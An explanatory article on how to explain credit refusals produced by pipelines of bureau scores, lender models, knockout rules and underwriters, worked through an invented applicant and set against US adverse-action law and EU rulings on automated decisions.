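# Explaining a decision made by a chain of models, rules and people

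## What a decision pipeline is, and why explaining its model is not enough

Banks, employers, landlords and welfare agencies rarely decide on an application in a single step. A bank may buy a loan applicant's credit score from another firm, feed it into its own model, check the application against fixed rules and refer doubtful cases to an employee. A decision pipeline is a series of such steps, using models, rules and people, that together produce one decision about a person. Each step takes in information and passes on a score, a verdict or a referral.

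Rules and people remain in these sequences partly because models do some jobs badly. *SMACE* (Lopardo, Garreau and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why firms put rules around their models. First, policy can change faster than firms want to retrain a model, so a lender that becomes cautious after a poor quarter finds it easier to edit one rule. Second, some requirements are strict, such as a minimum age of 21, and a model trained on past data will usually learn them only approximately.

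Most methods for explaining automated decisions examine one model at a time. A rejected loan applicant sees only the final decision, and in the United States the lender must give them the main reasons for it. The lender could look for those reasons by working out which inputs lowered its model's score, but that explanation can be accurate and still miss why the lender refused the loan.

### How steps combine

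*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) formally defines a decision pipeline. A straight pipeline has decision functions f₁ to f_T, one for each step, and a pass rule g after every step but the last. An application x enters at f₁. Each pass rule turns the output of its step into a 1, which sends x to the next step, or a 0, which stops the pipeline and makes the result FAIL. If x reaches the last step, the decision is the output of f_T. Each function after f₁ uses the application and the outputs of some number of earlier steps.

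In a filtering pipeline, every step gives a yes or a no, and only the yeses go on. An employer, for example, picks whom to interview and then hires from among those people. In a cumulative pipeline, later steps build on earlier results, as when a parole board has both the pretrial risk score and the sentence that followed. In an informed pipeline, a step receives summary statistics about how earlier steps turned out, such as the mix of ages and genders in the pool that applied for a job. Bower and colleagues also describe a looping pipeline, which does not follow the straight form. For example, a mortgage lender looks at an applicant's FICO score, a widely used American credit score, which already reflects earlier lenders' decisions that were themselves based on the applicant's score.

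Where the reason for a refusal lies depends on which of these arrangements the pipeline uses. In a pure filter, it lies at the step that stopped the application, and later steps are irrelevant. When scores accumulate, a step that never refused anybody can still cause a refusal two steps later. When a step considers the whole pool, part of the reason may lie with the other applicants. In a loop, it may lie in a decision a different lender made some years ago.

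Bower and colleagues studied fairness, but their findings are also a warning for explanation. Two steps can each treat a minority group fairly and still form an unfair pipeline. Their guarantee for the whole pipeline holds only if the interview stage already selects on the quality that the hiring stage will measure. That condition fails when an applicant has the right skills but a badly written résumé. They add that different parties, with different aims, may run the separate steps.

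Lenders can buy decision pipelines ready-made. LoanPro, a vendor, describes a decision engine that starts with "knockout rules", then fetches data from outside suppliers, runs predictive models, and ends with a manual review if the lender wants one. A knockout rule is a fixed condition that automatically denies an application, whatever the scores are.

The manual review often handles a gray band, a range of scores that sends the case to a person instead of approving or denying it. Mortgages that the US Federal Housing Administration insures go through a similar process. HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard*, an algorithm from the US housing department, returns either "Accept" or "Refer". "Refer" means that a human underwriter, the employee who judges the risk of a loan, must take over, and the lender may not deny a loan based on the scorecard alone. In insurance, *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models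 in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) describes an AI system that applies the rules of an underwriting guidebook and accepts a business's application, rejects it or refers it to a person. The AI is meant to decide the easy cases and leave the rest to underwriters.

The same credit bureau score can therefore lead to a loan at one bank and a refusal at another. According to the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), which US bank examiners use, each bank decides how to weigh scores, where in its process to use them, and where to set cut-offs based on how much risk it is willing to take. Explaining how the bureau calculated the score cannot by itself explain either bank's decision.

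### Attribution, counterfactuals and recourse

Explanation methods mostly come in two families. One divides up a number and the other looks for changes.

A feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. For an applicant with an above-average estimated risk of default, it might assign 2.5 percentage points of that risk to the size of the loan. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives this example and illustrates the Shapley value, the usual method for dividing the output. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. In a model, an input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

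The score A + B + 10AC + 10BC has three yes/no inputs and equals 22 when all of them are 1. Adding C last, after A and B, raises the score by 20. Adding it second raises the score by 10, and adding it first changes nothing, because C affects the score only in combination with A or B. Averaged over the six possible orders, C contributes 10, and A and B contribute 6 each. These shares add up to the full score of 22, a property known as efficiency.

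Until an input "arrives", the calculation needs a value to use in its place, which in this example is zero. In credit, the substitute values usually come from another applicant or a group of applicants. This is the baseline against which the attribution measures the person, and changing it can change which factor contributes most. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a simulated applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. The same model's decision on this applicant was explained against two baselines. Against a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the delinquency made the largest contribution to the shortfall. Against passing applicants with similar delinquency histories, who used 27% of their revolving credit on average, the applicant's use of revolving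 credit made the largest contribution.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the outcome to change. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant did not get a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. Their definition holds every other variable constant and prefers the smallest change that alters the outcome. Under a related condition from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, a set of inputs explains a decision if changing all of them changes the decision and changing only some of them does not.

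Recourse is a change that a person can make and that would turn a refusal into an approval. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) separates inputs that a person can alter, such as debt, from those that nobody can, such as age. A counterfactual about a fixed trait offers no recourse, even if it is correct. The paper sketches a list of changes that a refused applicant might receive, such as going from five credit cards to three or cutting current debt from $3,250 to $1,000.

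*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) makes a slightly different distinction, between why the bank refused the loan and what the applicant can do about it. In the survey's terms, answering the first question means finding a profile that would have got the loan. Answering the second means finding actions that would produce that profile, which requires knowing how the person's circumstances affect one another. For example, paying off a card lowers both the balance and the monthly bill, but a method that varies one input at a time would treat these as separate changes.

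### Dana's application

Dana, the personal loan applicant, is invented, and so are the bureau, the lender and all the formulas. The formulas are simple enough to check by hand.

Dana owes $8,000 on cards with limits totalling $10,000, so card utilisation is 80%. Dana missed a payment six months ago. Dana's debt payments are $2,300 a month, including the minimum card payment of $240 (3% of the balance). Dana's income is $5,000 a month, so the debt-to-income ratio, monthly debt payments divided by monthly income, is 46%. Dana has been in the current job for eight months.

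A credit bureau computes the bureau score and sells it to the lender. The lender's own model takes the bureau score as an input, so the bureau score is an intermediate score, meaning the output of one model that a later step uses. The lender computes its own score for every application, including those that the automatic-denial rule rejects.

| Part of the pipeline | How it works | Dana |
|---|---|---|
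| Bureau score | 720 − utilisation (%) + 2.5 × months since the missed payment (counting at most 24) | 720 − 80 + 15 = 655 |
| Lender score | 0.1 × bureau score − 0.4 × debt-to-income (%) + 0.5 × months in the job (counting at most 24) | 65.5 − 18.4 + 4 = 51.1 |
| Step 1: automatic-denial rule | Denies if debt-to-income is above 43% | 46%, so it denies |
| Step 2: score thresholds | Denies below 55, approves from 60, sends anything between to an underwriter | 51.1, so it denies |

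The card balance enters this pipeline twice, through utilisation in the bureau score and through the minimum payment in the debt-to-income ratio. The 43% limit has a real counterpart in HUD's *Mortgagee Letter 2013-05* (2013), which required loans with a debt-to-income ratio above 43% and a credit score below 620 to meet the full requirements of manual underwriting. Dana's lender instead refuses any application over the limit outright.

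### What an explanation of the lender's model leaves out

Suppose the lender explains only its own model, using a comfortably approved applicant as the baseline. This applicant uses 30% of the card limits, has missed no payments in the past 24 months, has a debt-to-income ratio of 35% and has been in the job for 24 months. The applicant's bureau score is 750 and lender score is 73. Dana's lender score is 21.9 points lower. Because the lender's formula is a weighted sum, each input's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the two applicants' values for that input, regardless of the order in which the inputs are added. The bureau score accounts for 9.5 points of the gap, the short time in the job for 8.0, and the debt-to-income ratio for 4.4.

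These figures are correct, and researchers call this quality faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines it as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. The paper also proves that three established measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, so even this standard is not fully settled. All three measures compare an explanation with a model, but the lender's model is only one part of what happened to Dana.

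The top reason on the list, the bureau score, is the output of another model. Dana knows that 655 is too low, but not whether the problem is the card balance, the missed payment or a mistake in the bureau's file. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) simulated this problem with home-equity loan data, feeding a fraud score and a credit score into a bank's model. An attribution of the bank's model ranked the two scores among the most important inputs, but Chen and colleagues note that such scores are opaque to consumers. When they carried the attribution back through the scores, the explanation included specific facts, such as the age of the applicant's oldest account and the time since the last delinquency. The bank could not have done this alone, because firms that sell scores keep their models private.

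The list omits the automatic-denial rule, and all three figures would stay the same if the lender abolished the rule. The debt-to-income ratio appears last because the model uses it too and gives it a modest weight. A reader of the attribution would think this ratio mattered least, although in step 1 it was enough on its own to refuse Dana.

The three-input example shows the opposite error. Suppose a system says yes whenever the score reaches 1. C has the largest Shapley value, 10 out of 22, but no influence on the decision, because it adds to the score only when A or B is present, and either of those already brings the score to 1. Fernández-Loría and colleagues conclude that explaining a prediction and explaining a decision are separate tasks. Lenders use costs, prices and cut-offs to turn predictions into decisions, and may well grant credit to a risky applicant who pays a high enough interest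 rate.

Counterfactuals have the same problem if they cover only the model. With everything else unchanged, a bureau score of 744 would raise Dana's lender score to exactly 60, the approval line. That is true of the model, but if Dana reached 744 with a debt-to-income ratio still at 46%, the pipeline would refuse the application again.

The lender could treat the whole pipeline as a single model and run the usual tools on its final yes or no. This takes the rule into account but explains little. Lopardo and colleagues tried it with a system of three conditions and a case that missed one of them by 0.1 and another by 0.5. SHAP, a common tool for estimating Shapley values, gave both failures −0.08. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the case, gave both −0.21. Equal blame is defensible when both conditions fail, but a person reading those numbers would not learn that one failure was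 a near miss.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues found a worse ambiguity. They computed Shapley values directly for the decision in two small systems. In one, A and B both had to change to flip the decision, and in the other, changing either was enough. The values were 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C in both systems, so someone deciding what to fix couldn't tell from them whether to change both A and B or just one.

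Lopardo and colleagues' method takes the rules into account and so avoids the flat scores. However, it assumes that no model takes another model's output as an input, and they think this holds in most real applications. Consumer credit looks like a large exception, because lenders routinely feed scores they have bought into their own models. Dana's case falls outside the assumption for this reason.

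Wachter and colleagues write that a person might want an explanation to understand a decision, to contest it, or to get a different one next time. In a pipeline, those purposes raise a handful of questions about Dana's refusal, and an attribution of the lender's model answers none of them.

- Which step refused the application, and would the refusal have stood without that step?
- On which facts about Dana did it rest, including facts that reached the lender only inside a bought score?
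- Where did each fact come from (Dana's form, an employer, the bureau's file), and was it correct?
- Who was responsible for each step: the bureau, the people who set the limit at 43%, or the people who built the lender's model?
- What would have had to be different for the whole pipeline to approve the loan, and how much of that could Dana change?

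## What a denied credit applicant must be told in the United States

Two federal laws govern what Dana's lender must disclose after refusing the loan. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) obliges the lender to give its reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) obliges it to disclose its use of a credit report or bought score, along with the main things that lowered the score. The official sample letters cover both duties in one document, so an applicant can easily mistake the things that lowered the score for the reasons behind the refusal. (European law and some newer state laws turn on a different matter, which step counts as the decision.)

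### The duty to give specific reasons

Congress passed the ECOA in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 it added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the detailed rules, Regulation B, and in 1985 proposed an official commentary to settle questions that lenders had raised. Its notice, reproduced in the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas's *Request for public comment on Regulation B* (1985), acknowledged that many lenders might find the duty to explain refusals burdensome, but said they generally recognised that it came directly from the statute. Because it does, an agency cannot end the duty by withdrawing its own guidance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, is now responsible for the regulation and the commentary.

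Once a lender has all the information it normally considers, it has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives the reasons or explains how to obtain them. The duty also applies when a lender closes an existing account or worsens its terms, unless the change affects substantially all accounts of that class. According to CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), these notices are meant to make discrimination harder, because lenders have to explain every refusal, and to help applicants improve their credit or get a lender's mistake corrected.

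The statute requires a lender to state its principal reasons for a denial and to be specific. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the notice section of Regulation B, adds in comment 2 that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Under comment 4, a lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored. It must also disclose every factor that was a principal reason for the denial, even if the applicant may not understand how that factor relates to repayment. The commentary gives the age of the applicant's car as an example.

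A notice can meet this test and still give the applicant little information. Under comment 3, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". By the same logic, Dana's lender could probably write "debt-to-income ratio" and leave out both the 46% and the 43% limit. Dana would then know which figure to improve but not by how much.

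The sample forms list common reasons, but lenders cannot simply tick the nearest one. For example, a lender that looks only at references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", even though the form offers "insufficient credit references". The CFPB's 2023 circular applied the same rule to complex models. If an algorithm rejects an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate, even if the lender sincerely believes that profession predicts future earnings. If a lender cuts a credit line because of where the customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender should tell the customer what kind of shop or purchase counted.

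### The separate credit score disclosure

The FCRA deals with information the lender got from outside sources. A lender that relied even partly on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file, must tell the applicant. It must also identify the company that supplied the report, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the "key factors" that lowered it, in order of their effect. The lender generally lists no more than four factors, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries into the applicant's file.

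The FCRA applies to anyone who takes adverse action based on a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers, whereas the ECOA applies only to creditors. If a landlord turns down a tenant because of a credit report, the tenant can find out where the report came from and, if the landlord used a credit score, what lowered it. But the tenant has no right under the ECOA to the landlord's reasons.

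Dana's disclosure would start with the bureau score of 655. Under the invented formula, someone with no balance on their cards and no missed payment in the past 24 months would score 780. Dana's card use takes off 80 points and the missed payment takes off 45, so the key factors would be card use and then the missed payment.

Under Comment 9, listing the key factors behind a credit score does not satisfy the ECOA, and neither does stating that the lender obtained and used a credit report. If a lender refuses someone because the report shows overdue debts, its notice has to name the overdue debts as the reason. The commentary gives no argument for the rule, but one follows from how a pipeline works. Key factors explain only the score, which the bureau produced. The bureau doesn't set the lender's limits or decide what else the lender considers, and the score may not have affected the decision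 at all.

Suppose Dana received only the key factors and decided to wait eighteen months, until the missed payment no longer counted. With the same cards, income and debts, the bureau score would rise to 700. Dana's time in the job would have passed the 24-month cap, and the lender score would reach 63.6, above the 60 needed for approval. But the debt-to-income ratio would still be 46%, so Dana would be denied again under the automatic-denial rule.

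Whether the lender owes the FCRA disclosure depends on where it got its information. If it took Dana's monthly debt payments from the bureau's file, the 46% is based partly on a consumer report. If Dana listed the payments on the application form and the rule alone decided the outcome, the lender may not have used anything from the report in its decision. PYMNTS similarly says that the rights of an applicant refused over rent history depend on how the lender obtained that history. ECOA requires the lender to give reasons wherever the information came from.

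### Which step the reasons must come from

Several of the official comments cover decisions that combine scores, rules and people. When a person decides by judgment, comment 6 requires the stated reasons to relate to what that person actually reviewed in the applicant's record. The creditor cannot lawfully cite a fact in the file that the person did not read, even if it looks damaging afterwards.

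Comment 7 covers systems that combine scoring with human judgment, and it ties the reasons to the component that the applicant failed:

- If the score leads to the denial, the reasons must relate to the factors scored.
- If the applicant passes the scoring stage and a person then refuses, the reasons must relate to what the person reviewed, even if the score had also used those factors.
- If the score falls in a gray band and a person then refuses, the reasons must come from both components.

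The same approach applies if the human assessment comes first. Under comment 8, a lender that refuses an application because of a factor that triggers automatic denial, such as a past bankruptcy, must disclose that specific factor.

These comments developed around scorecards and loan officers, but the Board's 1985 proposal suggests that a modern machine-learning model also counts as "credit scoring". The existing definition of a statistically sound credit system seemed to cover only systems that allocated points or weights. The Board proposed extending it to any system developed with accepted statistical methods, and gave decision trees as an example. On that reading, a lender using a large ensemble of trees has the same duty as one using a paper scorecard, and must find out which inputs actually counted against the applicant. The regulation leaves the lender some choice of method, and the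 commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

### Three versions of Dana's refusal

Small changes in Dana's circumstances move the refusal from one component to another, and the lawful reasons move with it.

| Dana's circumstances | Debt-to-income | Bureau score | Lender score | Who or what refuses | Required source of the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
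| As first described | 46% | 655 | 51.1 | Automatic-denial rule | The debt-to-income ratio |
| Income of $5,349 a month instead of $5,000 | Just under 43% | 655 | 52.3 | Score threshold | The factors in the lender's score |
| $5,000 of card debt paid off, original income | 43% | 705 | 57.3 | Underwriter, after a gray-band score | The factors in the score and those the underwriter reviewed |

With the original figures, the lender refuses Dana outright because her debt-to-income ratio is above 43%. Comment 8 applies, so the notice has to name that ratio. A notice listing only a low bureau score and a short time in the job would break the rule, even though both facts are true and were the two largest items in the attribution of the lender's model.

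It is less clear whether the lender may add those two facts to the notice. The lender had also computed Dana's score, and 51.1 would have led to a denial too. The lender could argue that it "scored" the bureau score and job history in the plain sense of comment 2. Dana could answer that neither was a reason for the denial, because the rule had already settled the matter. The comments do not resolve this, and the answer depends on what it means for a step to have decided the outcome.

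If Dana earned $5,349 a month, the same $2,300 of debt payments would be 42.999% of income, just under the 43% limit. The lender score would be 65.5 − 17.2 + 4 = 52.3, below the threshold of 55. Under comment 7, the reasons would have to come from the factors scored, which are the bureau score, the debt-to-income ratio and the time in the job. The notice could still list the ratio, but only if it was one of the main factors lowering the score. The 43% limit would no longer be a reason, since Dana met it.

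If Dana pays off $5,000 of the card balance and still earns the original $5,000 a month, card use falls from 80% to 30% and the bureau score rises to 705. The minimum card payment falls from $240 to $90, which lowers total debt payments to $2,150, exactly 43% of income. Dana passes the rule because it denies only above 43%. The lender score is 70.5 − 17.2 + 4 = 57.3, which is inside the gray band of 55 to 60, so the case goes to an underwriter.

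Suppose the underwriter reads Dana's employment record and refuses because eight months in the job is too short. A notice giving only that reason would honestly describe the underwriter's thinking but would be incomplete. Comment 7 also requires reasons from the score, because the score kept Dana from being approved and sent the file to the underwriter. The notice might have to add, for instance, the debt-to-income ratio or whatever held the bureau score at 705. The lender therefore needs a reliable record of what the model did and of what the underwriter read and thought, though the two may overlap.

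Underwriting for mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration seems to fit the gray-band pattern too. If HUD's scorecard returns "Refer" and the human underwriter then denies the loan, comment 7 appears to require reasons from both the scorecard and the underwriter's review.

### How the order of the steps changes the reasons

If the lender swapped its first two steps, applying the score thresholds before the 43% limit and stopping at the first refusal, it would still refuse Dana on the original figures, with the same formulas and limits. But it would do so because of the score of 51.1, and would never check the 43% limit. The reasons it gave would have to relate to the factors scored, and nothing would oblige it to mention the limit.

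The debt-to-income ratio ranked last of the three inputs in the attribution of the lender's model, so a lender that picked its principal reasons this way and listed two of them would omit the ratio. If the lender applied the rule first, the ratio would be the one factor the notice must contain. Both notices would follow the commentary and accurately describe how the lender reached its decision. If Dana received the score-based notice and spent eighteen months improving the score, Dana would learn of the rule only when refused again.

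The reasons a lender must give also depend on what its score thresholds mean. If a lender sends every applicant who scores 55 or more to an underwriter and never approves anyone on the score alone, 55 is a pass mark. Dana's 57.3 would pass the scoring stage there, and after the underwriter's refusal the reasons would come only from what the underwriter reviewed. Dana's actual lender approves people outright from 60, so 57.3 falls in a gray band, and the reasons must come from both the score and the underwriter's review, even though the score, the underwriter's view and the outcome are the same in both cases.

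An unscrupulous lender could exploit this by putting a vague step first and a revealing one later. More often, the order probably reflects cost, because a lender applies its cheap rules before it pays for data or staff time. Either way, judging whether a notice is lawful requires knowing the order in which the lender actually ran its steps, which a list of its criteria does not show.

### Refusals before the last step, and notices from several lenders

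A lender that refuses someone can owe the notice even if that person never completed a full application. Many lenders offer a prequalification check, in which a customer gives a few details and learns what loan might be available. Under the CFPB commentary, this remains an inquiry if the lender only explains the possible terms and the process. If the lender evaluates the information, decides that it would not approve the person and communicates that decision, it has denied an application and owes the notice. A lender whose website uses a knockout rule to screen people out on the first page may or may not owe the notice, depending on what the site collects and displays.

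A lender must still give reasons when an application is missing information. If it lacks the data it needs to decide, it may refuse on the ground that the application is incomplete. If it has enough data and makes a decision, it must give the real reasons. For example, if Dana had left out an employer's name but the stated debts and income already gave a debt-to-income ratio of 46%, the lender could not lawfully give "incomplete application" as its reason for refusing.

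Brokers and comparison sites may pass one application to several lenders at once. Comment 9(g) allows a single notice to cover all of them, sent by one of the lenders or an outside firm. The notice must give every lender's name and address. It must also either explain the applicant's right to a statement of specific reasons or list each lender's primary reasons and show clearly which reasons are whose. If one lender refused Dana over a 43% limit and another over a low score, a merged list reading "debt-to-income ratio, card use, time in job" would not comply. A lender is not liable for the outside firm's mistakes if the lender supplied accurate information in time and kept reasonable procedures to prevent violations.

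This comment covers parallel decisions by separate creditors, not the more common arrangement in Dana's case, in which one lender decides and another firm supplies a step. The bureau is not a creditor for Dana's loan, so ECOA does not require it to give reasons. Dana can learn about the bureau's part only through the key factors or through the lender's efforts to find out what lay behind the 655.

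### The rules as of December 2026

Lenders still have a duty to give reasons, although federal agencies have withdrawn some of the guidance around it. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022) stated that lenders owed specific reasons even when their algorithms were too complex for them to identify the reasons accurately. The agency withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, in a Federal Register notice covering 67 guidance documents.

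The 2023 circular on sample forms, the source of the profession and shopping examples, belongs to the same series and predates the notice, so anyone who wants to cite it as current guidance should first check whether it is on the list of 67. By its own terms, a CFPB circular is a general statement of policy that imposes no legal requirements on lenders. The key passages of the 2023 circular quote the statute and the official commentary, and a lender who ticks the nearest box on a form breaches those even if the circular has been withdrawn. A withdrawal would remove the agency's public commitment to a reading of the law, and with it some of the pressure on lenders to follow that reading when their models are hard to explain.

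The CFPB has also rewritten parts of Regulation B, in a final rule published on April 22, 2026 that took effect on July 21. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, restricted lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, and eliminated the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because it fell harder on a protected group. None of these changes concerns notices. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that strongly opposes the rule, lists the notice section, 1002.9, among the parts left untouched.

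The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to have the rule struck down, but Dana's right to reasons should be the same whichever side wins, because the rule did not amend section 1002.9. The notice is partly meant to expose discrimination, however, and the rule has changed what Dana could do with the reasons. If they included a neutral criterion that mostly shut out members of one protected group, that pattern would not violate the new Regulation B unless the lender chose the criterion as a deliberate proxy. According to NCLC, such a claim could still be brought under state laws or, for loans connected with housing, the Fair Housing Act.

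### What bank regulators have said about AI refusals

On November 4, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), its first guidance on how examiners should look into banks' use of AI. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for what most people call AI. The guidance does not bind banks, though they usually follow such documents closely, according to Schroeder's Reuters report, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026).

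The OCC's framework, summarised in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), covers credit decisions but contains little about the reasons an applicant should receive. In the OCC's view, AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, but its complexity and opacity may make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach. The framework lists explainability as one factor a bank may consider when rating the risk of a use, and notes that legally required notifications could apply. It sets no enforceable standard and does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite for AI.

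In April 2026 the OCC (2026), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their guidance on model risk and withdrew the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) quotes the OCC bulletin as excluding generative and agentic AI from its scope. The later November framework treats some model-risk principles as potentially "instructive" for AI. An examiner reviewing a pipeline in which a language model reads applications therefore has suggestions to draw on but few firm standards beyond the ECOA.

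The Federal Reserve's emphasis has varied. In July 2026 its top regulator, Michelle Bowman, argued that AI can expand access to credit and that banks should decide their own best uses for new technology (Campbell 2026, *Fed's Bowman*). In November the Fed cautioned that judging applicants on their rental or job histories can amount to unfair lending by proxy, according to PYMNTS. That warning concerns which factors a lender should use. A lender could accurately name "length of employment" on Dana's notice and still be using it as such a proxy.

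Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, said in late November that the OCC framework ignores the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, and leaves banks to work out for themselves what AI means for fair lending (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). Evan LeFlore, the group's director of AI, innovation and economic opportunity, asked how a bank that cannot explain a denial can "claim its processes are credible". A broader report from the group the week before had called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models.

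The article includes no response from the OCC. The closest thing to one is the framework's position that existing obligations continue to apply, which is legally correct because the ECOA already guarantees reasons for every refusal of consumer credit, whatever technology the lender used. The critics have a stronger case about enforcement. The CFPB has withdrawn its clearest statement that a complex algorithm is no excuse, and Cooley reports that the OCC has deferred its upcoming fair lending examinations. A lender that sends Dana a plausible but wrong reason now has less reason to expect an examiner to compare the notice with what the pipeline did. Better Markets' proposed audits would therefore add more than its proposed guarantee.

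## Which step counts as the decision in European and newer state law

Under US credit law, a lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant reasons, but a bureau that only sold the lender a score does not have to. European data protection law gives people rights against automated decisions, so a court must first determine which step was the decision. In a pipeline, a firm the applicant has never dealt with may have made it. Colorado's new law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, instead depends on whether an automated output influenced the result.

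### When producing a score is a decision

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German company involved. SCHUFA sells banks scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

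The dispute was about whether Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applied to SCHUFA. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article did not apply to SCHUFA if it had only prepared a decision that the bank then took. The German court hearing OQ's appeal saw that this would leave her without an explanation. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

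The EU court closed this gap by reading "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Producing the score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with the person. The Court accepted the German court's finding that too low a score led to a refusal in almost all cases, and did not itself measure how heavily banks relied on SCHUFA's scores. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that the ruling relies on this finding.

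The ruling affects more than explanations, because the Court treats Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions. An automated decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A scoring firm whose score counts as a decision must therefore qualify for an exception itself. The German court seriously doubted that German law provided one, and the Court left that question for it to resolve.

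### Whether Dana's bureau has decided anything

Suppose Dana's lender and bureau were in Germany. Whether the bureau had made a decision would depend on how strongly the lender draws on its score, which is hard to tell from the invented formulas. Someone who has used all of their card limits and has just missed a payment gets a bureau score of 620. With a debt-to-income ratio of 35% and two years in the job, that person gets a lender score of 62 − 14 + 12 = 60, and the lender approves the loan. Unlike in the SCHUFA case, a bad bureau score here does not lead to refusal almost every time, so the bureau could argue that it makes no decision.

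Dana could answer by pointing to the individual refusal. On an income of $5,349 a month, the loan is refused because the lender score falls below the threshold. A bureau score of 780 instead of 655 would have raised the lender score to 64.8, enough for approval. But on the original income, the bureau score makes no difference. SCHUFA does not settle whether a court should look at the lender's usual practice or at the individual case, because the two did not conflict in that dispute.

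Dana would have rights against the lender in any event. When the 43% rule refuses an application with no employee involved, the lender itself has made a solely automated decision, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An underwriter's refusal in the gray band would probably fall outside Article 22 if the underwriter exercised real judgment. Even then, the bureau's score could count as a decision, because the SCHUFA test depends on how heavily the lender relies on the score, and an employee can rely on it as heavily as software does.

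### What a scoring firm must explain

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit, so that score was very unlikely to be the assessment that had led to the refusal.

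An Austrian court had ruled that the firm owed CK more information, and a second court had to decide what to enforce. Its expert recommended disclosing CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also recommended a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answer.

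The EU court recognised a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, but did not require the expert's package. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every automated step meets that standard. The complexity of the system does not excuse the firm from explaining it. For a credit profile, the court suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

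Each firm in a chain can give such a counterfactual only for its own step. Dana's bureau could truthfully tell her that using 30% of her card limits instead of 80% would have raised her score from 655 to 705. It could not tell her whether 705 would have secured the loan, because it does not know the lender's score thresholds or the lender's 43% limit. The lender knows those but not the bureau's formula. Dana would have to ask both firms and combine their answers herself, because the judgment does not require either firm to do it for her.

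The words "actually applied" still protect Dana from an explanation of the wrong step. If the 43% rule led to the refusal and the lender described only its scoring model, it would be explaining a procedure that did not produce the result. The Court took a similar view of CK's two conflicting assessments. If the real assessment differed from the one she received, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had reached the real one.

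A firm that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, but the Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. Dana's bureau might therefore be able to keep its formula from Dana, but not from the authority reviewing the dispute.

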